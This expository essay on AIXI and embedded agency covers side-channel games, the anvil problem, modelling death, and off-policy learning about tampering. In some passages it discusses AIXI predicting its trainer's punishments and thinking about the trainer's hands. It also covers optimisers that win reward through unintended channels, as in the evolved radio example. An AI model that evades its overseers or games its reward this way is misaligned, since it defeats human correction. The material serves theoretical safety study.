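In the 2014 game the best program avoids the demanding calculation. The box might reward a program that does the calculation slowly. Suppose reversing the hash releases 3.6 million joules, and the agent's machine can give off 100 watts without setting off the thermometer. A program that spreads the work over ten hours stays within the limit and collects ten prizes. One that finishes in ten minutes gives off 6,000 watts and gets none. Both would output X, and Hutter's model ignores running time, so they count as the same agent.

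Soares asks whether a clever agent could compute X without getting too hot, and answers that this depends on the agent's environment and hardware. He concludes that no combination of an agent and an environment in the Legg-Hutter measure can express the game. This conclusion goes further than the 2014 example because it concerns how the measure scores every agent, including agents that could manage their own heat.

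### Adding a heat sensor

A reader of the 2015 report suggested giving the agent a sensor that measures the heat from its own hardware. The agent would receive the readings as part of its observations and could learn from experience which actions lead to high temperatures. People find out what their bodies are doing in roughly the same way.

Soares replied that the Legg-Hutter measure cannot represent the game because it has no channel for heat from the agent to the environment. A sensor doesn't supply one, since it adds a channel from the environment to the agent. He allowed that some high-scoring agents might succeed if given a heat channel, but the scores don't measure this ability, so there is no reason to expect them to succeed. He thought AIXItl would almost certainly fail because it cannot limit its computing for a few turns.

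The 100 rounds support his claim. With a sensor, AIXItl would read a high temperature in every round, whatever command it sent. It would learn that Rob is always hot, and perhaps that Omega defects against hot robots, but neither fact would earn it another point.

A sensor becomes useful if the robot can also change its temperature. Suppose one of AIXItl's commands switches on a powerful fan for the next round. AIXItl could learn that the fan keeps Rob cool, that Omega cooperates with a cool Rob, and that exploiting then yields 3. Its heavy computing would even be an advantage. But the fan only moves the heat elsewhere, and a more careful Omega could measure the exhaust air or how much electricity Rob uses.

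Another critic objected that a human being cannot make her brain stop giving off heat either. A reader answered that people can sit in a bath of ice water, or take alcohol or a sedative to reduce their mental capacity for a while. The ice bath removes heat, as the fan does, whereas alcohol or a sedative reduces the thinking that produces it.

### Adding an action that saves computation

A designer could give AIXItl a similar option by adding the command "cooperate for the next $n$ rounds". During those rounds, a tiny program plays for Rob and AIXItl does not run. When AIXItl runs again, it receives the total reward from the rounds it skipped.

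AIXItl's actions now affect whether it is running, so an environment in Hutter's sense can respond to whether it is running. AIXItl can try the new command, find that it gets a reward of 2 for each round it sleeps through, and use the command again. As with the virtual machine, the agent is still AIXItl by Hutter's definition.

Once AIXItl has learned this, it does well. If $n$ has no upper limit, AIXItl plays one hot round, sleeps through the other 99, and earns 199. If it can sleep for at most nine rounds at a time, it wakes in every tenth round and earns 190. The simple cooperator still earns 200, because it never had to learn to stop calculating.

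That first calculation matters more when there is only one round. If AIXItl wakes up in front of the prize box, its heat destroys the box before AIXItl can send the command to sleep. To get a prize, AIXItl would have to make its decision earlier, somewhere its heat does no harm, and leave a program to deal with the box.

Two readers of *Failures of an embodied AIXI* made similar proposals, although they were discussing self-modification. One proposed the virtual machine with a backup, in which AIXItl is stored and inactive while the program it wrote runs. The other suggested that an approximation of AIXI could choose the "thoughts" of a simpler agent below it. Either design could produce a program that responds to what it observes while using little power, or one that reverses the hash slowly enough to win ten prizes. But neither lets AIXItl choose how large a calculation it uses to make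 that choice, so an observer can still react to that calculation.

### A test on video games

*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries the same remedy on DQN, a practical program that learns to play Atari games by using a neural network to estimate the value of each action. DQN normally makes 12 decisions per second. The modified version chooses an action and its duration, which is 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the usual interval, and does almost no computing until that time is up. Each decision reduces its reward by a fixed amount, set for each game to DQN's average reward per time step.

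The new program made 3.6 decisions per second on average, less than a third as many as DQN, and scored higher than DQN in 75% of the 46 games compared. Its worst result was 30% below DQN's. It also learned when to make fewer decisions. In Pong, it tended to make more decisions just before hitting the ball and fewer afterwards. In Breakout, it made more as the ball sped up and fewer while the ball was trapped behind the wall of bricks.

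The higher scores are not clear evidence that saving computation improves play. Both programs trained for 40 million decisions, so the one that decided less often saw more of each game. Orenstein and colleagues list this among several possible causes, including better exploration. The experiment does show that an ordinary learner can control its own computing once the amount depends on its actions and its reward includes a penalty for computing. But the control is coarse, because the program can only choose how often to decide, and every decision runs the full computation, however easy the situation.

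### Scoring programs on a particular machine

These remedies change the agent. One can also change the definition of success, so that it compares programs running on a machine instead of policies. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe a definition of this kind, called bounded optimality, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in 1995, before AIXI existed. A particular computing architecture, with its limits on time and memory, determines which policies are available. At each step the program runs for a fixed slice of real time, such as 0.01 seconds, and it carries on from there at the next step. The best program for a machine $M$ is then

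$$p^* := \arg\max_{p\,\in\,P_M} V(p, M)$$

where $P_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run and $V(p, M)$ is the expected value of running program $p$ on it. A slow program loses value if its answer arrives too late.

Speed is easier to include in a score than heat. Two programs that send the same commands at the same moments may still run at different temperatures, but a score based only on the content and timing of their commands would be the same for both. To cover the Heating Up games, $V$ has to account for everything that happens when $M$ runs $p$, including the heat. On Rob's machine, the simple cooperator then scores 2 per round and AIXItl scores 1.

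The best program now depends on the hardware. If Rob had better cooling, it could find the exploit without warming up, and the best program would use it to earn 3 points per round. AIXI is supposed to be one ideal for all environments, but this definition gives a different ideal for every machine. The program does avoid spending computation on deciding how much to calculate, because the designer can look for $p^*$ on another computer, far from Omega's thermometer. But if the designer doesn't know how Omega behaves, the program has to learn this while it runs, and that computing gives off heat that Omega can measure.

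Game theory also changes when computation can reduce a player's payoff. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, develop a general framework for such games and report that some standard results no longer hold. For example, a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone, may not exist. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, both players do best to choose at random. If choosing at random reduces a player's payoff slightly more than always playing the same move does, each player would rather pick one move. But then the other player can beat that move, so no pair of strategies is stable.

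### The heat of a human brain

In a later discussion, one defender of AIXI argued that people ignore the 30 watts of heat their heads give off and still count as intelligent, so it seemed unreasonable to demand more of AIXI. His opponent agreed that waste heat hardly matters for people, but thought it might matter for advanced agents on powerful hardware, especially when they deal with one another, because nobody knows what a very capable observer could deduce from it.

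The objection is right about most human affairs. A brain's power use changes little between rest and hard thought, so an opponent would learn almost nothing from a thermometer. Other signs of thinking do matter. A poker player who hesitates over a difficult hand reveals that it is difficult, but she can learn to take the same time over every hand or to decide quickly. AIXItl can do neither unless a designer adds that ability.

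Computers already leak more information than brains do. Attackers have recovered secret keys from smart cards by measuring how much power the chips draw while calculating. This supports the reply, although those attackers were after secrets inside a machine, while Omega only wants to know whether Rob is working hard. How often such leaks would decide the outcome between advanced agents is still guesswork. Soares thought such situations might be rare and called the game a minor example, but he held that an ideal agent should be able to win it.

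### The evolved radio

A designer can deal with heat by giving AIXItl a heat sensor and a sleep command, but other side channels may remain, including some the designer has never thought of. A 2002 experiment shows how this can happen with real hardware.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. A computer program connected ten transistors in different ways, tested each circuit physically, and bred new circuits from the best ones. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Ten of the twenty runs succeeded. Some other circuits had high scores, but when the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope, they found no stable oscillation. These circuits were using the tracks of the printed circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The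 signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to be mistaken for the circuits' own output.

Nobody had designed those tracks to receive anything. Some other circuits in the same series of experiments worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, and others stopped working when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged.

The circuit received radio signals from outside, whereas the heat in Soares's games flows out from the agent. Soares cites the experiment to make a different point, that a powerful optimiser may obtain its reward in ways its designers assumed were impossible. But the computers that emitted the radio signals did so as a by-product of running, so for them the channel ran outward, and a search process with no knowledge of radio produced a circuit that used those signals.

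## Can AIXI learn from experience that it has a body?

An agent's body can affect the world through its heat and readable code, and the world can also affect the body. If an anvil falls on the computer running AIXItl, the calculation stops. AIXItl has no command for choosing its code or temperature, but a robot that can lift and drop things can choose whether to drop an anvil on itself. Whether it chooses sensibly depends on what it can learn about the machine it runs on. Most people in this debate discuss AIXI rather than AIXItl, and assume for the sake of argument that some machine could run it or come close.

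### The anvil problem

In a 2008 blog comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He argued that neither can represent an event in the outside world that changes how it computes. Fox's wiki article *Anvil Problem*, which quotes the comment, traces this problem to Hutter's formula, under which AIXI plans as if it will be there to take the best action on every later turn, even if the plan has already destroyed the machine.

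AIXI does try things to see what happens. In the example with two buttons, it gave up a certain reward of 0.5 to find out whether the other button gave 1. Dropping an anvil is another action it has never tried. Suppose AIXI has 100 turns left and receives 0.5 on each if it leaves the anvil alone. It gives probability $g$ to hypotheses in which dropping the anvil leads to a reward of 1 per turn, and probability $1-g$ to hypotheses in which only zeros follow. Dropping the anvil has an expected total of $100g$, and leaving it alone yields 50, so AIXI drops it only if $g$ is above one half. If AIXI were receiving 0.05 per turn, any $g$ above one twentieth would be enough.

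Curiosity would therefore lead AIXI to destroy itself only if it also expected something good, or at least tolerable, after the anvil falls. Cole Wyeth, a researcher who has debated the problem with Hutter, points out that nobody has argued it very rigorously. Critics have good grounds for saying that AIXI might fail to protect itself, but those grounds don't prove that it would destroy itself.

### Actions fed into physics from outside

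An early forum discussion gave a reason why AIXI might expect to survive. Let $P$ be a short program that computes the whole universe, including the computer that runs AIXI. An environment in Hutter's sense takes in actions and gives out percepts, and $P$ does neither. A programmer could turn $P$ into an environment by adding code that writes AIXI's actions onto the computer's output port and reads AIXI's percepts from its input port. Call the result $E$.

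If an anvil crushes the processor but leaves the ports intact, the added code in $E$ still puts AIXI's actions at the output port on every turn, so crushing the processor affects AIXI's later actions no more than crushing a chair would.

Another participant doubted that $E$ would remain the simplest hypothesis. The processor computes AIXI's actions by the laws of physics. Once AIXI had observed enough physics, and enough machines like its own, the added code would look like a needless exception to those laws, and a program without it would be simpler.

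But a program without that code ignores AIXI's actions, so it adds the same amount to the expected reward of every action. If AIXI gives such a program a probability of 99% and $E$ a probability of 1%, the comparison between actions depends entirely on $E$. AIXI could be almost certain that a machine computes its actions and still decide as if they came from outside physics.

A third kind of program avoids both problems. It feeds in AIXI's actions while the processor is intact, then simulates the physics without them. Dropping the anvil would end AIXI's influence in this environment, so AIXI has a reason to avoid it. The program is computable, so AIXI's hypothesis class includes it, but its extra condition makes it longer than $E$. If the condition adds ten bits, the program starts with 1/1024 of $E$'s weight. Both programs predict the same percepts until the processor breaks, so no observation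 before then can change the ratio. To change it, AIXI would need to experience some lesser damage that $E$ fails to predict.

### A machine in the mirror

Several readers of Soares's 2014 essay thought AIXI could learn from experience that it has a body. One of them imagined a robot in a room with a mirror. The robot has a camera, motors and a sealed box that carries out AIXI's calculation. AIXI looks for programs that predict its percepts, and some of the best will simulate a room containing a robot and output what reaches the robot's camera. Everything outside the sealed box obeys computable physics, so AIXI can model it in detail. It can learn that all its influence passes through the motors, and that a robot with broken motors moves nothing. The reader thought this was all AIXI needed to know.

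*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the dispute as a dialogue between Bensinger and an invented defender of AIXI. The defender proposes adding a scanner that reports the state of each of the machine's transistors to AIXI as a percept. Engineers could then make small, barely safe changes to the hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse and letting AIXI see its right arm slow down. After enough of these changes, AIXI would know which hardware changes go with which changes in behaviour.

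Readers of the dialogue proposed ways for AIXI to experience destruction and survive it. One proposal was to run a single AIXI on several machines in different places. When a machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer receive percepts or act in that place. If this lowers its rewards, it has a reason to protect the remaining machines. Another proposal was to put several AIXItls in a room and let each read the others' percepts. When an anvil falls on one of them, the rest read garbage from it and may conclude that anvils are bad for machines of their kind. A critic replied that the survivors' own percepts continue, so a twin's destruction is just one more observation to them.

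The case of the single AIXI with many machines is the stronger of these, because the machines lost are AIXI's own. But it learns only what happens when some of its machines are left. Bensinger also thought that AIXI would never connect its hardware with its own reasoning, however much information it had about the hardware. AIXI could predict every reading of the scanner and still assume that its future actions will follow from correct calculations on correct memories. Soares made the same point about memory errors. He argued that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its calculations, but it wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from changing them.

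### Planning for the turns after the anvil

The reader who proposed the mirror eventually found that the simulation never computes how the signal from the robot's camera produces the next voltage on its output wire. On each turn, AIXI's formula supplies an action, and the simulating program sets the voltage on the output wire to match. The program then computes what happens in the room and what reaches the camera, but the formula supplies the next action too. Even if a laser cut the simulated robot in half between its input and output wires, the formula would still set the output. He accepted that this was the boundary his opponents had in mind, though he later wondered whether Hutter's formula had to work this way.

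AIXI therefore plans actions for the turns after the robot's destruction. This does no harm if it expects those actions to achieve nothing. Suppose AIXI's leading hypothesis predicts a reward of 0 on every turn after the anvil falls, whatever AIXI does. The formula still picks an action for each of those turns, but every option is worth 0. AIXI expects more reward with a working robot, so it leaves the anvil alone.

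The danger comes from hypotheses in which AIXI keeps some influence after its body is destroyed. *The Problem with AIXI* suggests that AIXI might expect to see better without its camera if grit on the lens has spoiled its view before. It might also expect to lift heavier objects if its commands no longer had to go through its clumsy body. Experience of partial damage doesn't exclude these hypotheses, since total destruction could have different effects. Bensinger compares them to the human belief that brain injury impairs the mind but death frees it.

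### Mistakes that cannot be undone

AIXI could drop an anvil on its computer to test the hypothesis that it would survive, but if the hypothesis is false, no agent will be left to use the result. Roughly, an environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any situation to any other. A maze with no one-way doors is ergodic, but Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is not, because a box pushed into a corner stays there. A player who can restart the level may learn from this mistake, but AIXI can't learn from crushing its computer, because the computer can't be restarted.

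Learners like AIXI can be proved to end up doing as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start, but the proofs rely on conditions such as ergodicity. Without such conditions, no agent can have this guarantee. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can never return. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 on every later turn and the right door to 0. In another, the rewards are swapped. Whichever door the agent takes, it does as badly as possible in one of these worlds. One of AIXI's critics agreed that this problem is not specific to AIXI, and thought AIXI would behave fairly sensibly with the information it had, provided that the environment really was separate from it.

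AIXI's defenders answer that somebody could keep it safe while it learns. A parent commenting on Bensinger's essay wrote that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago by this kind of mistake if nobody had watched over them. Bensinger accepted the comparison. He replied that if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one, then his criticism was "very wrong", and that the question is whether it ever does.

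### Death as missing probability

An agent cannot learn from its own death, but it can assign death a probability in advance. In Bensinger's dialogue, the defender of AIXI suggests extending the hypothesis class with programs that can output a special symbol for death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found that AIXI's beliefs already contain something equivalent.

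Some programs in AIXI's hypothesis class fall silent, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. If $h$ is the history and $a$ the next action, the missing probability in an environment $\nu$ is

$$L_\nu(h,a) := 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Suppose only two percepts are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no percept has nothing to respond to and never acts again. They proved that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0, so it can account for death in its plans without an explicit idea of it.

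The scale of the rewards then matters. Suppose an agent knows its environment and has ten turns to live. Staying on a path earns it 0.6 per turn, or 6 in total, while stepping off a cliff kills it at once and earns 0, so it stays on the path. If every reward is lowered by 1, staying on the path yields −0.4 per turn, or −4 in total. The agent now steps off the cliff, which still yields 0 because missing probability counts as 0 on any scale.

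Such a shift normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every option equally. Here it does, because an agent that dies early avoids the remaining penalties. Martin and colleagues proved in general that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1, and seeks it if all rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safety device, by building an agent that destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so.

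AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, and the longer it survives, the lower its estimate of its chance of dying. Suppose that an environment kills the agent with probability 1/6 on every turn. AIXI also considers a safe version of this environment, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills. Each turn that AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the deadly environment, relative to the safe one, by 5/6. If the two start with equal weights, AIXI gives the deadly environment a probability of about 14% after ten turns and about 2.5% after twenty, although the true risk on the next turn is still one in six. Only AIXI's own death would be evidence for the deadly environment, and AIXI never observes it. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero on the path it actually takes.

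AIXI can keep believing in dangers that it never encounters. If the path is perfectly safe and stepping off the cliff is certain death, AIXI stays on the path, and nothing it observes there is evidence against the cliff being deadly.

These results place death within AIXI's hypothesis class, contrary to Yudkowsky's claim that it could not comprehend suicide. They don't show whether AIXI would connect death with anvils. The theorems concern environments that stop sending percepts, and AIXI would still have to learn that crushing its computer stops them. Wyeth thinks it would learn this under some conditions. Bensinger objected that a program that halts is a poor model of death, because it describes the end of everything rather than a world that continues without the agent. This objection matters for an agent that cares what happens after it is gone, but AIXI cares only about its own future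 rewards, so the difference doesn't affect its decisions.

### Souls and pain

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. People believed for centuries that their minds were separate from their bodies, and the belief mostly did them no harm, so a false theory of the mind need not lead to reckless behaviour.

One reader replied that people who believed in souls also felt pain when they hurt themselves, and asked what AIXI has instead. He suspected that belief in a soul could be dangerous by itself, and suggested that early Christianity had to declare suicide a sin because it seemed like a shortcut to heaven. Another reader pointed to people who cannot feel pain. Some go blind after poking themselves in the eye, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on an injured foot until it turns septic. People may avoid injury because of pain,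 rather than through the ordinary learning that Hutter's comparison credits.

Wyeth answered that designers can give AIXI pain too. Sensors on the robot's body could lower the reward whenever something threatens to damage it. The designer doesn't need to define which parts of the world belong to AIXI, and AIXI can avoid pain long before it understands what pain indicates. AIXI also won't expect rewards after death if it treats the end of its percepts as a reward of 0 forever.

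Pain of this kind protects AIXI only against dangers that give some warning. In *The Problem with AIXI*, the defender proposes that a human trainer press a punishment button whenever AIXI goes near a volcano or a cliff. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the trainer. If it met a danger that the trainer wouldn't recognise, it would expect no punishment and have no reason to hold back. It might also notice that punishments come from the trainer's hands and consider what would happen without them. And small punishments near a cliff edge don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. To outweigh that possibility, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI does.

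Sensors in the robot's body avoid the problem of the trainer's hands, but someone still has to decide what they respond to. It would be better if an agent as capable as AIXI could learn why damage is bad. People can learn this. When surgeons put electrodes into a patient's brain, the patient's behaviour changes, and anyone can infer that the brain produces the behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could draw this inference, until they found that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

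### Off-policy AIXI

AIXI's formula determines what AIXI does after any history that its own choices could produce, but not after a history that contains an action it would not have chosen. Such histories, called off-policy, occur only if something interferes. Wyeth uses the term "action corruption" for interference that replaces a chosen action with a different one.

The obvious way to extend the definition is to let AIXI read the record of past actions, however strange, and continue as well as it can from there. Wyeth compares this to a player who takes over the controller after watching a foolish friend play a video game. The player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves. If an electrode in its processor changed its actions, this AIXI would treat them as someone else's bad moves and learn nothing about electrodes.

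Wyeth's alternative ignores the record of actions and keeps only the percepts. On each turn it works out, from the first turn onwards, what AIXI would have chosen:

$$a^*_t := \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Off-policy AIXI then acts as if it had taken the actions $a^*$. Suppose it chooses left, but an engineer holds a magnet to the processor and the arm goes right.

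| | AIXI with the obvious extension | Off-policy AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Action in its history | Right | Left |
| Percept | Magnet on the case, arm moves right, reward 0 | The same |
| What it can learn | Moving right earned 0 | With the magnet there, choosing left moves the arm right |

For off-policy AIXI, the interference is a fact about the environment, and AIXI is good at learning such facts. Wyeth suspects that human memory works in a similar way. People observe their hands moving and hear themselves speak, but it is not obvious that they also remember the choices behind those actions. He admits that this argument is far from rigorous.

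He also proved a theorem about the new definition. Let $f(a'_i \mid a_i, h_i)$ be the probability that interference turns the chosen action $a_i$ into $a'_i$, where $h_i$ is the record of what was actually done and perceived before turn $i$. For any environment $\mu$, define a corrupted environment $\mu_f$ that includes the interference in its rules:

$$\mu_f(e_1\dots e_t \mid a_1\dots a_t) := \sum_{a'_1\dots a'_t}\;\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a_i, h_i)\;\mu(e_i \mid h_i, a'_i)$$

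The sum runs over everything the interference might have done. The theorem compares off-policy AIXI, acting in $\mu$ while $f$ interferes with its actions, with AIXI acting undisturbed in $\mu_f$. Both receive any given sequence of percepts with the same probability, so they have the same expected reward.

The proof starts from a fixed sequence of percepts. Off-policy AIXI's choices depend only on these percepts, so it chooses $a^*_i$ on turn $i$, whatever the interference did earlier. The probability of the percepts is then the sum above with $a^*$ in place of $a$. In $\mu_f$, nothing interferes with AIXI's actions, so it also chooses $a^*_i$ on each turn, and the probability is the same sum. The proof fails for the obvious extension, because AIXI's next choice under that extension depends on the corrupted actions in its history.

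For example, suppose the reward is 1 whenever the arm goes left, and the magnet reverses AIXI's command one time in five. Off-policy AIXI chooses left and receives 0.8 on average. In the corrupted environment, the rules move the arm left only four out of five times that AIXI chooses left, so AIXI again receives 0.8 on average.

The proof works for any deterministic policy, however bad. The result is useful because AIXI's hypothesis class contains $\mu_f$ whenever the interference is computable, so AIXI can learn about the interference like any other feature of its world. Wyeth concludes that off-policy AIXI deals with computable action corruption optimally.

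### Teaching by tampering

To help AIXI generalise from magnets to anvils, which the theorem does not mention, Wyeth proposes training it before it receives powerful motors. Engineers would show it data about the outside world and tamper with its processor in ways that do no lasting harm. Because the tampering works through physics, AIXI would come to give more weight to corrupted environments in which the interference depends on what happens to the processor. It could also watch itself in a mirror and compare the movements it chose with those it made. AIXI would then see a falling anvil as interference that never ends, perhaps with a reward of 0 forever.

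AIXI would believe that the processor can spoil its choices, but still not that the processor makes them. Wyeth thinks AIXI is unlikely to go further and conclude that physics determines all its movements and that its choices do nothing. Its movements are hard to predict from the physics of its processor, but when nobody is tampering, they can be predicted perfectly from the chosen action $a^*$. The hypothesis that its choices matter therefore gains weight only when nobody is tampering, which is also when they do matter.

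This gives AIXI the experience of lesser damage that $E$ could not provide. AIXI must still extrapolate from small disturbances to total destruction. That extrapolation relies on its preference for simple hypotheses, and Wyeth does not prove how much tampering would be enough. He regards the argument as solid only for a machine that approximates AIXI very well. A real machine would often miss the best action even without interference. It might then treat its own past errors as corruption and conclude that more computing power would reduce them, but Wyeth has not been able to prove that it would. One reader thought an agent would learn about damage more easily than about improvement, because it can foresee roughly what it would lose by becoming less capable, but not what it would do if it were ten times more intelligent.

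### Effects that leave the machine

Wyeth's definition handles memory errors, which were Soares's original example, as long as the errors show up as altered actions. In Soares's later games, the effects run in the opposite direction, and Rob's commands are carried out exactly as chosen. No actions are corrupted, so $\mu_f$ is the same environment as $\mu$, and off-policy AIXI behaves exactly like AIXI.

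A robot can protect its processor with ordinary actions such as stepping away from the anvil, but understanding the processor better still does not give it a command to rewrite its code or calculate less.

Soares's original claim about what AIXI can represent was too broad. AIXI can represent a robot with a camera and motors, a fault that changes the robot's movements, and an end to AIXI's own percepts. It can also learn from bad results that something about its machine provokes other agents. But it still treats its choices as coming from outside the machine, and the argument about two programs with the same policy still applies.

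No environment in the Legg-Hutter measure replaces an agent's actions, so off-policy histories never arise there. AIXI therefore gets the same score with either extension, although only one would let it learn anything from an electrode in its processor.

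## Can the effects of being read or predicted be treated as part of the environment?

In the Precommitment and Heating Up games, AIXItl can learn to predict its rewards correctly, even if it never learns that its code or its heat causes them. AIXI's defenders can argue more generally that any particular agent runs one particular program, so whatever that program leaks is a fact about the agent's environment, which AIXI could learn like any other.

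### Folding the leak into the environment

Let $p$ be the agent's program, $h$ the history before the present turn, and $a$ the action it takes. If $p$ uses no random numbers, it performs the same calculation whenever it receives the same percepts. On given hardware, its registers, running time and heat therefore depend only on $p$ and $h$. Write $L(p,h)$ for all of these together, and let $W(e \mid h, a, \ell)$ be the probability of percept $e$ in a world whose inhabitants may respond to a leak $\ell$. Substituting one into the other gives

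$$\mu_p(e \mid h, a) := W(e \mid h, a, L(p,h))$$

For a given $p$, the right-hand side depends only on the history, the action and the percept, so $\mu_p$ is an environment in Hutter's sense. If the program uses random numbers, the history still determines the probability of each leak, and $\mu_p$ can average over the leaks.

For example, suppose a program solves puzzles for a customer. It takes a second to solve an easy puzzle and a minute to solve a hard one. The customer pays 10 for a correct answer, but only 5 if the program takes longer than thirty seconds. One can also describe these payments as 10 for an easy puzzle and 5 for a hard one. This description doesn't mention time, yet it predicts every payment the program will receive.

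If $W$ and $L are both computable, AIXI's hypothesis class contains $\mu_p$, so a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins applies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that if an agent gives its true environment any positive starting weight, its predictions about the rest of its history converge to the true probabilities, even if the world keeps changing. The total error is at most proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by that weight, so the agent learns simple environments quickly.

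In the discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, one of AIXI's defenders gave another reason to expect this to work. He argued that if people could learn facts about the observable world that Solomonoff's method could not, human learning would have to be uncomputable. Soares granted that the method gives the best model available for a given set of starting weights, and doubted only that Solomonoff's weights were the right ones.

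### Worlds too large to consider

The theorem requires the true environment to have a positive starting weight, which the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a "grain of truth" in 1993. This condition is hard to meet when agents have to predict each other.

Imagine two players who each consider a range of strategies that the other might use, and who each choose the best response. Player 1's best response may lie outside the range that player 2 considers. Adding it to that range changes player 2's beliefs, and so perhaps her own best response, which may now lie outside player 1's range. Adding that one can change player 1's best response again. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of possibilities that already contains the best responses to itself. AIXI's hypothesis class is not such a set, because it contains only computable environments and AIXI is not computable.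 (Researchers later found one with the help of reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult them.)

When an agent's code leaks, the difficulty depends on what the leak reveals. If observers notice only that AIXI is hot, $L$ has the same value on every turn and is easy to compute. But suppose a display on AIXI's case shows the first decimal of the reward it expects, and AIXI can see the display in a mirror. No program can compute this digit in general, so $\mu_p$ may lie outside AIXI's hypothesis class.

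The defender who appealed to human learning thought a good approximation would be enough, because AIXI could give high probability to programs that simulate an agent very much like itself. A critic answered that the approximation would have to become more accurate as observations accumulated, which would require longer programs with smaller starting weights. AIXI might still predict well for long periods, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

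Limiting the computation creates a similar problem. Soares considers a predictor that uses only programs shorter than $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per turn. Running them all takes more than $t$ steps. Any world that contains the predictor has to carry out those steps too, so it exceeds the limit and the predictor excludes it. In Soares's words, the predictor "would assign zero probability to its own existence". Raising $t$ doesn't help, because the predictor's own computation grows with it.

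Soares gives AIXItl as an example of such a predictor, but the example doesn't quite fit Hutter's definition. The limits apply to AIXItl's candidate agents, not to environments, so AIXItl doesn't automatically exclude large worlds. But none of its candidates has enough time to simulate a world that contains all of AIXItl.

An agent can also predict well without simulating everything around it. A bounded predictor could use the short rule "Omega keeps its cargo", which takes almost no time to compute, while giving zero probability to every world large enough to contain itself. Size matters more when the percepts depend on fine details of the agent's own calculation, as with the display. The agent then has to reason about the results of calculations it cannot finish. Soares calls this logical uncertainty, and wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of it existed.

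### Actions the agent never tries

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers only histories that the agent's own policy produces. If two environments make the same predictions for every action the agent takes but different predictions for one it never takes, the agent's observations will not change their relative weights.

Suppose an agent has two buttons, and left gives a reward of 0.4 per turn. In a kind world, right gives 1 per turn. In a harsh world, pressing right once makes the reward 0 on that turn and every later turn. If the agent gives the harsh world a probability of 3/4, pressing right has an expected value of 0.25 per turn, so it presses left. Left gives 0.4 in both worlds, so the probability stays at 3/4 however long the agent lives. If the world is in fact kind, the agent gets 0.6 less than it could on every turn, even though it predicts each reward correctly.

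AIXI's starting weights alone cause this. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a theorem limits how much changing the universal machine affects Solomonoff's predictions, but no such theorem is known for AIXI. They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Even a foolish policy qualifies, because some environment rewards it.

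Leaks make the problem worse, because the right prediction for an untried action may be unclear. Suppose an observer reads the agent's program, works out that it will press left, and prepares a reward accordingly. What would the observer have prepared if the agent had pressed right? One answer is to hold the observer's preparations fixed and change only the button. Another is to assume that the agent had a different program, which the observer read instead. Emmy has the same difficulty with the actions she doesn't take. The formula for $\mu_p$ requires a percept for every action, so whoever writes down $W$ has to choose an answer.

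*AIXI and Existential Despair*, a forum post about a physical approximation of AIXI, takes this worry furthest. It predicts that the agent will explain the world by physics alone, doubt that its decisions have any effect, and start to behave "completely erratically". This is a conjecture, and Wyeth's argument about tampering supports the opposite conclusion, since AIXI's choices predict its movements perfectly when nobody is interfering. But if an agent did reach that state, it could not learn what other behaviour would have led to by observing more of its own.

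### Being predicted and being inspected

Suppose AIXI overcomes both difficulties and learns $\mu_p$ exactly, including how it responds to untried actions. AIXI can then choose the best actions for an agent that runs $p$. But a different program would face a different environment. If someone replaced the puzzle solver with a faster program that gives the same answers, the customer would pay 10 for every puzzle. The slow program cannot earn that much by changing its answers. Likewise, in the Precommitment game, AIXItl's best actions earn 1 point, while another program earns 100.

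This loss depends on what the observer responds to. A predictor responds to what the agent would do in various situations, while an inspector responds to how the code is written or how it runs. One can tell them apart by replacing the agent's program with another that computes the same policy. A predictor will treat the new agent the same way, but an inspector may not.

An observer that reads an agent's code is not necessarily an inspector. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that an observer with an agent's source code may be unable to extract the exact probabilities of its actions, but can always estimate them by running the code many times. An observer that does this responds only to the agent's policy. In the Precommitment game, Omega aims to predict Rob but works as an inspector, because it checks the layout of Rob's registers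 instead of simulating Rob.

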